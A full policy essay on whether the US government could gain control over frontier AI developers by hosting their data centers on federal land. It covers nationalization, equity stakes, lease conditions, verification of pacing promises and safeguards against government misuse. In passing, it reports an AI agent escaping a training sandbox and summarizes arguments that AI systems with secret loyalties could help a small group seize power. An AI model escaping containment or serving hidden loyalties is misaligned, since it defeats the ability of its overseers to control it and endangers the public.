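This second proposal combines hosting terms with legislation, because Congress would write the terms and agencies would apply them at each site. The Constitution gives Congress broad power over federal land, so it could write other conditions into law too. For example, it could require every federal data center lease to include the security and evaluation duties from Biden's order. A later president couldn't then remove those duties from new leases by executive order.

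However, the institute's own conditions wouldn't give the government much leverage over frontier developers. OpenAI couldn't own or run a data center on federal land under these rules, and would presumably train its models on private land instead. The proposal would prevent public land from serving private AI companies, but to influence how those companies train, the government would need a law that covered their other sites.

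## When control amounts to nationalization

Under the AI Now Institute's rules, public institutions would own any data center on federal land from the start. A government that leases land to private companies could gain similar control more slowly, by adding loans, purchases and shares to the lease until the government makes the developer's main decisions.

### Ownership and control

In a legal nationalization, the state takes title to a company or its property, usually under a new law and with compensation. Britain did this to its coal mines in 1947. In a temporary seizure, the government runs the property but the owners keep title, as the United States did with coal mines in 1943. A step-in right lets a government do something similar under a contract. Partial state ownership means the government holds some of a company's shares, which may or may not give it much say.

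De facto nationalization is government control over a company's main decisions while private owners keep legal title. It is hard to recognize because it needs no new law or change of owner. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, accepts that a state can control a company without owning most of it. The examples in its guidance include long-term rights to use substantial parts of the company's assets and, "in exceptional cases", contracts that give the state decisive influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.204 Control*, part of the US rules on foreign investment, also covers special shares, informal arrangements, and power over important matters "whether or not exercised".

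Four questions help to show whether a government controls an AI developer:

1. Who chooses what the company trains?
2. Who decides which people and organizations may use its models?
3. Who appoints its managers?
4. Who receives its income?

Income is the weakest evidence of control, because a heavy profits tax gives a government much of a company's income without any say in its decisions. A government that decides the other three questions has nationalized the company in practice, even if shareholders keep all the profit. Deciding only one of them isn't enough. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, but Anthropic still chose its managers and training runs.

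The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are an example of de facto nationalization. Their federal regulator took control of both in September 2008 and replaced their chief executives. From 2012 the Treasury took nearly all their profits, though private investors still owned shares and could trade them. Officials presented the arrangement as temporary, but it was still in place in 2025.

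### Four hosting arrangements

The table applies the questions to a developer that uses the example site.

| Arrangement | What to train | Who may use it | Managers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ground lease | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer's board | Developer's; government gets rent |
| Lease with a 10 percent reserved share | Developer decides, with less capacity | Government controls its own share of the computers | Developer's board | Developer's, minus the value of the share |
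| Government-financed site | Developer decides, unless the loan has conditions | Same | Developer's board; lender may replace the site tenant after a default | Government gets rent and loan payments |
| Government is landlord, lender, main customer and shareholder | Developer decides, under heavy pressure | Government has a large say | Board, perhaps subject to a veto | Divided |

An ordinary ground lease falls far short of nationalization. So does a reserved share, since a tenth of the example site's computing is only 2 percent of the developer's total.

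A loan can give the government much of the tenant's income without much control. If the government lent the tenant 80 percent of the $12 billion for buildings and power equipment, at 6 percent over 20 years, the tenant would pay back about $0.84 billion a year, more than half of the $1.5 billion it earns from the developer. A real loan would probably be smaller, because the Energy Department's loan office finances only energy projects. The government would have a strong claim on the tenant but still couldn't tell the developer what to train.

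The last arrangement is difficult to judge because the government might have no right to choose the developer's chief executive, yet a sensible board would probably consult officials before choosing one. Officials could stop buying from the developer, refuse permission for its next building and call in its loan if it defaulted. Whether this amounts to nationalization depends in practice on whether the developer can still refuse what officials ask.

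Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 partly because the Pentagon was a small customer. Its $200 million contract was less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic had reached by May (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). If the government had been buying 40 percent of Anthropic's output, refusing would have put about $19 billion a year at risk.

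### Intel and U.S. Steel

A large shareholding can give a government less control than a single special share. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel under other programs. Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes* describes the stake as non-controlling and passive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

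On paper, then, the deal gave the government a share of Intel's future profits and almost no say in the company's decisions. But the government had been able to threaten Intel's management before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Trump dropped the demand after meeting Tan, and the deal followed.

U.S. Steel gave the government a "golden share" in 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026), including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and shifting jobs abroad. Nippon Steel owns the company and receives its profits.

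The golden share had an effect within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. U.S. Steel reversed its decision.

A golden share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before starting a very large training run or releasing a model. The government would then have a veto over both decisions without any right to the profits. This is less than full control, because the government could block a training run but couldn't order one.

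### Federal money in AI companies

Lichtenberg reported that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimates the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies. No frontier developer appears to be among them yet, but Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI would donate its shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

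In July the Financial Times put the proposed government stake in OpenAI at 5 percent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and noted that the government would then have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Quartz (2026) reported that other big AI companies would each contribute 5 percent to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. It also reported that the plan might need an act of Congress. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out.

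Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in children's savings accounts, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller 2026, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*). Shares spread across millions of savings accounts would give the government much less influence than a block of votes in one fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public fund holding those shares would have votes and board seats. Its half of the votes would fall just short of a majority, but the other shareholders could match it only by voting almost unanimously, so the fund would probably control who ran the companies.

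Tom's Hardware reported that Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total roughly $340 billion a year and would have to come from profits or share sales. An analyst quoted by Semafor expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time.

So far, federal loans have gone more to power companies than to AI companies. In November 2025, the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. That month, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee financing for AI infrastructure. After an outcry, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centers. OpenAI has a guarantee from Nvidia for its data center at Portsmouth.

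### The drift argument

A government might end up controlling AI developers without ever deciding to. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization rarely begins with a seizure. It starts with things like equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers and the government come to depend on each other more.
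2. Each crisis leads the government to add a condition.
3. The government seldom removes conditions.

The first premise is plausible. Developers need the government's help with power, permits, chips and access to foreign markets, and the military wants the best models. But OpenAI's dependence on federal land is still small and may remain so, because much of the Portsmouth complex could end up on private land.

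Events in 2026 are good evidence for the second. Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, prompted a debate about who should control such models. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, but some AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access regardless. Later in June, the government imposed the restriction on Anthropic's models after officials learned of a possible way around the safeguards on one of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that control may advance more through improvised responses like these than through legislation.

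The third premise is the weakest. The Commerce Department lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models on July 1, after a few weeks at most. Trump had already rescinded the 2023 reporting requirements and Biden's conditions for data centers on federal land. Ownership can end too. The government held about 61 percent of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009 and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government took control of in 2008, are a counterexample.

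A small model shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose crises add one condition every two years on average, and the government drops each existing condition with probability r in any year. After t years, the expected number of conditions is:

N = (0.5 / r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵗ)

Over a 50-year lease, the government would accumulate about 16 conditions if r is 2 percent, but only two if r is 25 percent. The AI conditions that have ended so far each lasted less than two years, which suggests a high r. But this sample is biased toward short-lived conditions, because nobody knows yet how long the surviving ones will last. The content of the conditions matters more than their number, since a single veto over the choice of chief executive would outweigh a dozen reporting duties.

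Putting a condition in a lease doesn't make it much harder to remove unless someone has come to rely on it, as a military command would if it used its share of the computers.

### What works against drift

Private funding is probably the strongest counterforce to nationalization, because a developer that can borrow from banks and sell shares to investors has less need of a federal loan. But that funding could dry up when the developer needs it most. OpenAI has been losing a lot of money, and internal projections of its total losses through 2029 range from $44 billion in Lichtenberg's article to $115 billion in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan 2026). If investors stopped funding it, the government could go from hosting its compute to being its main shareholder very quickly through a rescue like the one at General Motors.

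A developer with several sites can also resist longer, because it would still have the others if a government controlled everything at one of them.

Rival hosts also give developers some protection, but it is limited. A developer that disliked federal terms could move to private land in Texas or a campus in Abu Dhabi, but US export law would still apply to its chips and models. The Cairo Review suggests that customers may leave instead. If Washington can cut off access to American models without much explanation, foreign customers have more reason to use Chinese models that they can download and run themselves.

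When a government depends on a supplier, officials are reluctant to damage it, as they were with SpaceX. But the Cairo Review lists military dependence among the likely triggers for tighter control, since a state that relies on a model will want guaranteed access to it.

Even a determined government would find a developer's physical assets much easier to control than its researchers. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that AI companies increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, buildings, turbines and grid connections. Governments have long experience of redirecting such assets, but much less of directing researchers.

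### Forecasts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner thought officials wouldn't leave something so powerful to a startup. The project might work through defense contracts or a joint venture, so the government wouldn't have to buy the companies. No such project exists yet, but the forecast could still come true.

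Later in 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis expected "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually uses more of its powers over developers as its security worries grow. It argued that a single takeover was unlikely. Events since then have supported much of this. The government has restricted who may use particular models, threatened a developer with the Defense Production Act and discussed buying shares, while the companies have remained private.

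Convergence Analysis seems to have overestimated how much American officials' preference for free markets would hold them back. A Republican administration has since bought stakes in about 20 companies. Convergence Analysis also expected rivalry with other countries to drive most of the escalation, but the biggest confrontation so far was over an American supplier's contract terms.

Grogan calls government control of AI "predictable". The paper compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. It argues that governments always take charge of the military and intelligence uses of such technologies, though they don't necessarily own them. It also reports that officials were drafting purchasing rules that would give the government an irrevocable right to any lawful use of the AI it buys.

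Cryptography doesn't support this argument well. In the 1990s the US government wanted a way to read encrypted messages and restricted exports of strong encryption. It largely gave up on both, and ordinary phones now use strong encryption. Grogan's claim is easier to defend if it covers only what the government does with its own systems, but then it is little help in predicting who will control the developers.

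Grogan also argues that leading models no longer require enormous training runs. If that were right, hosting would give a government little leverage. But five months after the paper came out, OpenAI signed its lease for 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth, partly for frontier training.

### Arguments for and against nationalization

In March 2026 Altman said it had long seemed that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that nationalization didn't seem very likely on the current path, Futurism reported. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, thinks it is more likely. In June he told Silicon Valley that people who wanted to nationalize the leading AI companies had the momentum, and that executives who boasted about replacing workers were helping them.

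In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take the companies without rescuing their owners, who would get "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment would make this difficult because it requires just compensation. Anthropic alone was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, which helps explain why a government might prefer control without ownership.

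David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. According to Fortune (2026), he could "almost support" the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that calls for public ownership recur with every major new technology.

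The Cato Institute's objection also applies to small stakes. After the Intel deal, its economist Scott Lincicome warned that political considerations would increasingly drive the company's decisions. The government's stake was passive, so the worry is about informal influence. That is also the main concern when a government landlord becomes a lender and a customer.

Congress has considered studying nationalization. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The department would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for responding if AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might be able to escape human control seemed likely to arise. Senator Marsha Blackburn included the bill in a much larger draft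 in March 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) cited the nationalization study as one of the draft's faults.

Neither proposal has become law. If one did, the department studying whether to nationalize OpenAI would also be the landlord at Portsmouth, and it could ask for the company's code, training data and model weights.

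## Whether this leverage makes AI safer

The best reason to give a government influence over AI developers through their data centers is that it might stop one of them from training a dangerous model. That argument has four premises:

1. The government finds out about the training run.
2. It judges the danger correctly.
3. It can stop the run through the site.
4. The developer can't simply continue elsewhere.

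If each of the four premises had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time.

### Finding out about the run

Large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield argues for overseeing AI through its computing power because AI needs "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", which only five to ten companies can afford. A government that hosts the training would know roughly how many chips its site can run. Belfield also describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a run nobody reported. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's code stays private.

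Officials can know that a company is training a model without knowing that anything is wrong. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. A government that hosted the compute and monitored its power supply would probably have noticed nothing unusual. To learn of an event like this, a government needs either a report from the developer or people inside the company.

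Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do the same. Such evaluators would learn far more than the government could as a landlord, and they could do their work without the government owning the land.

### Judging the danger

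A government has some advantages in judging a model. It has classified knowledge about weapons, and it usually doesn't profit from the model's release. But even experts with good access find the evidence hard to interpret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Officials at an agency that hosts a developer's training compute would normally see much less evidence.

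Officials are likely to make mistakes even if they are good at telling dangerous training runs from safe ones. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 runs are dangerous, and that officials correctly classify 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 90 percent of the safe ones. They would stop 18 dangerous runs and 98 safe ones, or more than five safe runs for each dangerous one. If each stop lasted 30 days and cost the developer $0.55 billion, as at the example site, the mistaken stops would cost about $3 billion for each dangerous run stopped.

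The $3 billion cost might still be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe, but it is high if better safeguards could have fixed the problem after training. The calculation also leaves out the two dangerous runs that officials would let through.

Governments can also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. For example, an agency that needs four months to assess a 90-day training run will finish a month after the run ends.

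### Stopping it through the site

Switching off a data center is easy, but a host may have no quick legal way to do it. Eviction takes months, and the published American terms don't appear to include a step-in right. A future lease could include a suspension clause letting the government pause training at the site for a fixed time without ending the lease.

It isn't clear how much a pause would improve safety. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

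The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) calls this slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but the reasoning behind it is sound. While one training run waits, the company's researchers keep finding better methods. Lifland (2026) warned in an earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that these unused improvements can pile up and produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes.

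Hosting is a weak way to slow AI down, because a host that stops one run at one site leaves the researchers free to continue. But sometimes officials want only a short stop. If thieves are copying the weights, or a model in training is attacking other computers, shutting down the site for three days could prevent serious harm.

### Continuing elsewhere

Suppose the government shuts the example site 40 days into a 90-day training run that uses all 800 megawatts. The developer has a saved copy of the weights and needs a week to restart the run at its other sites, which have 3,200 megawatts. For the table, suppose also that the sites can work together and that the run speeds up in proportion to its power supply.

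| Computing the developer finds elsewhere | Time to finish, including the move | Effect on completion |
|---|---|---|
| 320 MW | 132 days | 82 days late |
| 800 MW | 57 days | 7 days late |
| 3,200 MW | About 20 days | About 30 days early |

In the last row, the shutdown leads the developer to finish the dangerous model sooner, because it drops all its other work. No company would do this lightly, since it would have to stop serving customers. But a developer that cared a great deal about one model could finish it despite losing a fifth of its computing power.

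Spreading a training run over several sites is possible but harder than the table suggests. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across multiple data centers in 2023. The main obstacle is the connection between sites. For a model with a trillion weights, an update of two bytes per weight takes 1.6 seconds to send at 10 terabits a second. If the sites exchanged updates after every one-second training cycle, they would spend most of their time waiting. Exchanging them every 100 cycles would add less than 2 percent to the training time. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that small models could learn about as well with 500 times less communication, though the largest models may lose more performance.

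The size of frontier training runs is the best reason to think a host government might have real control. Belfield cites an estimate that a frontier run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030. A developer with one site that large couldn't easily move the run if its other sites were much smaller. Portsmouth could become such a site if most of it ends up on federal land.

Better algorithms weaken that control over time. Ball puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year. Taken literally, this means a model that needs the whole 800-megawatt site this year would need about 160 megawatts next year. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that much of the recent acceleration in progress seems to come from using computing more efficiently, not from having more of it. Rival companies could also train a similar model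 within months, so a government would have to stop them too.

Hosting leverage is therefore useful for safety in a narrow set of emergencies at very large sites, but it is a poor general way to prevent dangerous training.

### Holding developers to their own promises

A less ambitious option is for the host to enforce only the promises that developers have already made, so that it wouldn't have to decide which runs are dangerous.

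Some developers seem to want help slowing down. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

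Voluntary promises are easy to break when breaking them is profitable. If the developer at the example site promised a six-week delay and left its chips idle, keeping the promise would cost about $0.7 billion. Suppose the lease made breaking the promise grounds for termination, and the developer stood to lose $18 billion. Breaking the promise would then stop being profitable once the chance that the government would both detect the breach and act on it reached about 4 percent. A developer with spare capacity whose tenant bore the loss on the buildings would stand to lose only $1 billion, so the chance would have to reach 70 percent. Anthropic's real delay costs less to keep because smaller-scale research continues on its chips.

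Such a clause would help only if it covered the right companies. OpenAI appears to be the only frontier developer named in a published plan for federal land, and its rivals could keep training on private land. A developer might insist that its promise last only as long as its competitors kept similar ones.

### What a host could check

The proposals of late 2026 would be difficult for a government hosting the compute to enforce. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that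 broke the rules.

A host could penalize a developer, but hosting the compute would not give it the model's perplexity score, because measuring perplexity requires running the model on text it hasn't seen before. Kaplan (2026) also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model more capable without changing its score, so it would be unwise for a 50-year lease to rely on this measure.

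Amodei's November essay proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Checking compliance with such a waiting period would require knowing, at every site, which model the company's researchers and AI agents were using and for what purpose.

A third proposal, from the AI Futures Project, would cap the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the checks it would need in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job with its chips, time, user and purpose, then publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for outside auditors to verify. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing in this category and might cut it to about 20 percent. Dean and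 Larsen think strong audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the company could misuse 240 of its 4,000 megawatts without the auditors noticing.

| Promise | What a checker would need | What a landlord could see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the next large training run | Activity at every site | Signs of training at its own site |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Records of which model does which work | Almost nothing |
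| Stay within a perplexity limit | The model's score on new text | Nothing |
| Cap computing for capabilities research | Complete logs, sorted by purpose | The site's total capacity |
| Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators' account of their access | Whether they can enter the building |

Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs verified records of all the developer's computing, because a developer could otherwise break the rules on machines the auditors don't know about. Switching off the chips is the only thing a host does well, but it could also help auditors by confirming how much computing is at its site, which would give them one figure that didn't come from the developer.

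The last promise in the table may suit a lease best, because evaluators can fairly easily tell whether they have the access they were promised. Anthropic plans to have them check measurements that include how it divides its computing and how well it oversees its AI agents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A lease could make the evaluators' continued access a condition of using the site.

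Even perfect enforcement achieves little if the promise being enforced is weak. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate isn't independent of Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words. The computing cap would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay.

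Governments also have no settled definition of "slowing down" that they could write into a lease. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

### How a host could misuse its power

The same clause that lets a government stop a dangerous training run would let it hurt a developer it dislikes. It might not need to invoke the clause. If a company's chief executive criticized the president, the landlord agency could take an extra six months to approve the next building. The delay would be harder to challenge in court than ending the lease, because officials could claim they were being careful.

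A host could also demand fewer safeguards. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. A few months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models because of worries about weak safeguards, so the government has pushed in both directions within one year. A developer that accepts a broad suspension clause from an administration worried about safety may later face an administration that thinks safety measures are the problem.

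Favoritism is another danger. If frontier companies are only a few months apart, a 30-day suspension could decide which of them leads. A government that owned shares in one developer would profit from delaying its competitors. Officials might act on that incentive without admitting it even to themselves, by being quicker to see danger in a competitor's training run.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection is that a government could use its control over computing to escape checks on its own power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. They describe three ways this could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to particular leaders, they could have secret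 loyalties, or the group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Hosting mainly affects the risk of exclusive access. A president who could displace a site's other users in an emergency might run military or surveillance systems on a scale no opponent could match. One of the restrictions Anthropic defended, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, addresses a danger close to the one the report describes. But the president would also need a capable model and people willing to operate it, and a ground lease provides neither.

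The danger would grow if all frontier training moved to one project. Davidson and Hadshar leaned against such a project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), largely because it would concentrate power. A single project might reduce racing between American companies, but it would also remove the rivals that could expose or resist its misuse.

Belfield is more favorable to a joint project, as long as no single country runs it. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he argues could be safer and less open to misuse than a project led by either large technology companies or a single state. Allied governments could presumably object if Washington tried to use the project against its own citizens, whereas a data center on an American army base would have no partners to object.

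Ball doubts that anyone should have absolute control over AI development, and thinks no one could achieve it anyway because the technology spreads so fast. If Ball is right about the spread, a host's control would be temporary, but it could still do a lot of damage while only a few sites can train the best models.

### The landlord's conflict of interest

A government that receives computing power as rent has a reason to keep a risky site running. If the Army had a 10 percent share of the example site, it would lose about $49 million worth of computing in a 30-day shutdown. It might also have to find somewhere else to run payroll or military systems. This disruption would be tiny compared with a catastrophe, but it would fall on the agency deciding whether to shut the site down, while everyone would share the danger of keeping it open.

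The Army might also want the model. If a training run promised a better system for defending its networks, officials might accept a risk that a regulator with no stake in the model wouldn't. The White House added to this pressure in a June directive that told national security agencies to move faster on AI. The directive also told them to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). An agency can follow both instructions by tightening security at a site, but pausing a run there would conflict with the instruction to move faster.

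An agency that collects only cash has a milder version of the same problem. It would lose rent in a shutdown, and officials who had promoted the project would look foolish.

### The case that companies are more dangerous

Some critics worry more about leaving these decisions to companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public while its chief executive wants to slow AI down. A rule that slows every company may suit the one in front. Voters also can't remove a chief executive, and *AI-Enabled Coups* treats both company leaders and politicians as people who might seize power.

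Lifland accepts that officials will have to make contested judgments about which models to block, and sees "many huge problems" with giving them that power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. OpenAI replies to this sort of argument that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition does help prevent that, but it also makes each company afraid to slow down.

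Amodei wants the government to be able to block both training and release, so he isn't asking the public to rely on companies' goodwill either. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These are good arguments for public control of some kind, but they support legislation better than leases. Elections, open debate and courts are the main reasons to trust a government more than a company, and a privately negotiated lease avoids much of that scrutiny. Government leverage may not restrain company power if officials and a favored developer want the same thing.

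### Safeguards

Amodei would require decisions to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process". For a host government, that process could include six safeguards, most of which take time.

Congress could list in a statute the events that justify suspending a developer's access to compute, such as an ongoing theft of weights or a refusal to run an agreed test. This would reduce the danger of retaliation, because criticizing the president or turning down a military contract wouldn't be on the list. It wouldn't delay a suspension when a listed event occurs, but if a new kind of danger appears, officials would have to wait for Congress to amend the list. A broad trigger such as "unacceptable risk" would avoid that delay but restore much of the opportunity for abuse.

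A notice period protects a developer from sudden demands and gives it time to fix a problem. But a pause announced in advance is nearly useless against a developer determined to continue, because copying the weights can take minutes. Even half an hour's notice, enough to save the training run's progress, would be too much if someone were stealing the weights. A lease could allow an immediate pause of a few days and require notice for anything longer.

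A decision-maker who doesn't answer to the landlord agency would have less reason to favor one company or protect the rent. Briefing that official might take a day or two if they already had AI experts on staff, and weeks if they didn't. Independence is also hard to guarantee, because the people in charge of a federal body can change quickly, as they did when President Trump removed several TVA directors in 2025.

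At Fort Bliss, the Army could remain the landlord and receive its computing while a civilian agency decided on suspensions. The Interior Department made a similar split after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. Its Minerals Management Service had both collected revenue from offshore oil leases and policed safety on the rigs. Different bodies now handle leasing, revenue and safety. The Army and the civilian agency would need time to share information, perhaps hours if they had practiced. Separating the roles wouldn't help against a president who gave both agencies the same order.

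A judge can stop a suspension that is really a punishment. Requiring the government to get permission first may delay a suspension by days or weeks, but letting it act first harms a wrongly suspended developer until the court rules. American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize national security wiretapping immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side, but an AI developer should be able to argue its own.

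Publishing every lease would let competitors see whether one developer got an easier deal, and let voters see what officials may demand. It might slow negotiations but wouldn't delay an emergency response. Some security details would have to stay secret, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a model for handling them. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether the missing evidence mattered to its findings.

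Several of these could be combined. For example, a listed event could let a civilian agency pause training immediately for up to seven days, and only a court could extend the pause. At the example site, a false alarm would cost the developer about $0.16 billion, including three days to restart, compared with $0.55 billion for a 30-day stop. But the developer was assumed to need only seven days to move the run, so the pause would have to cover its other sites too.
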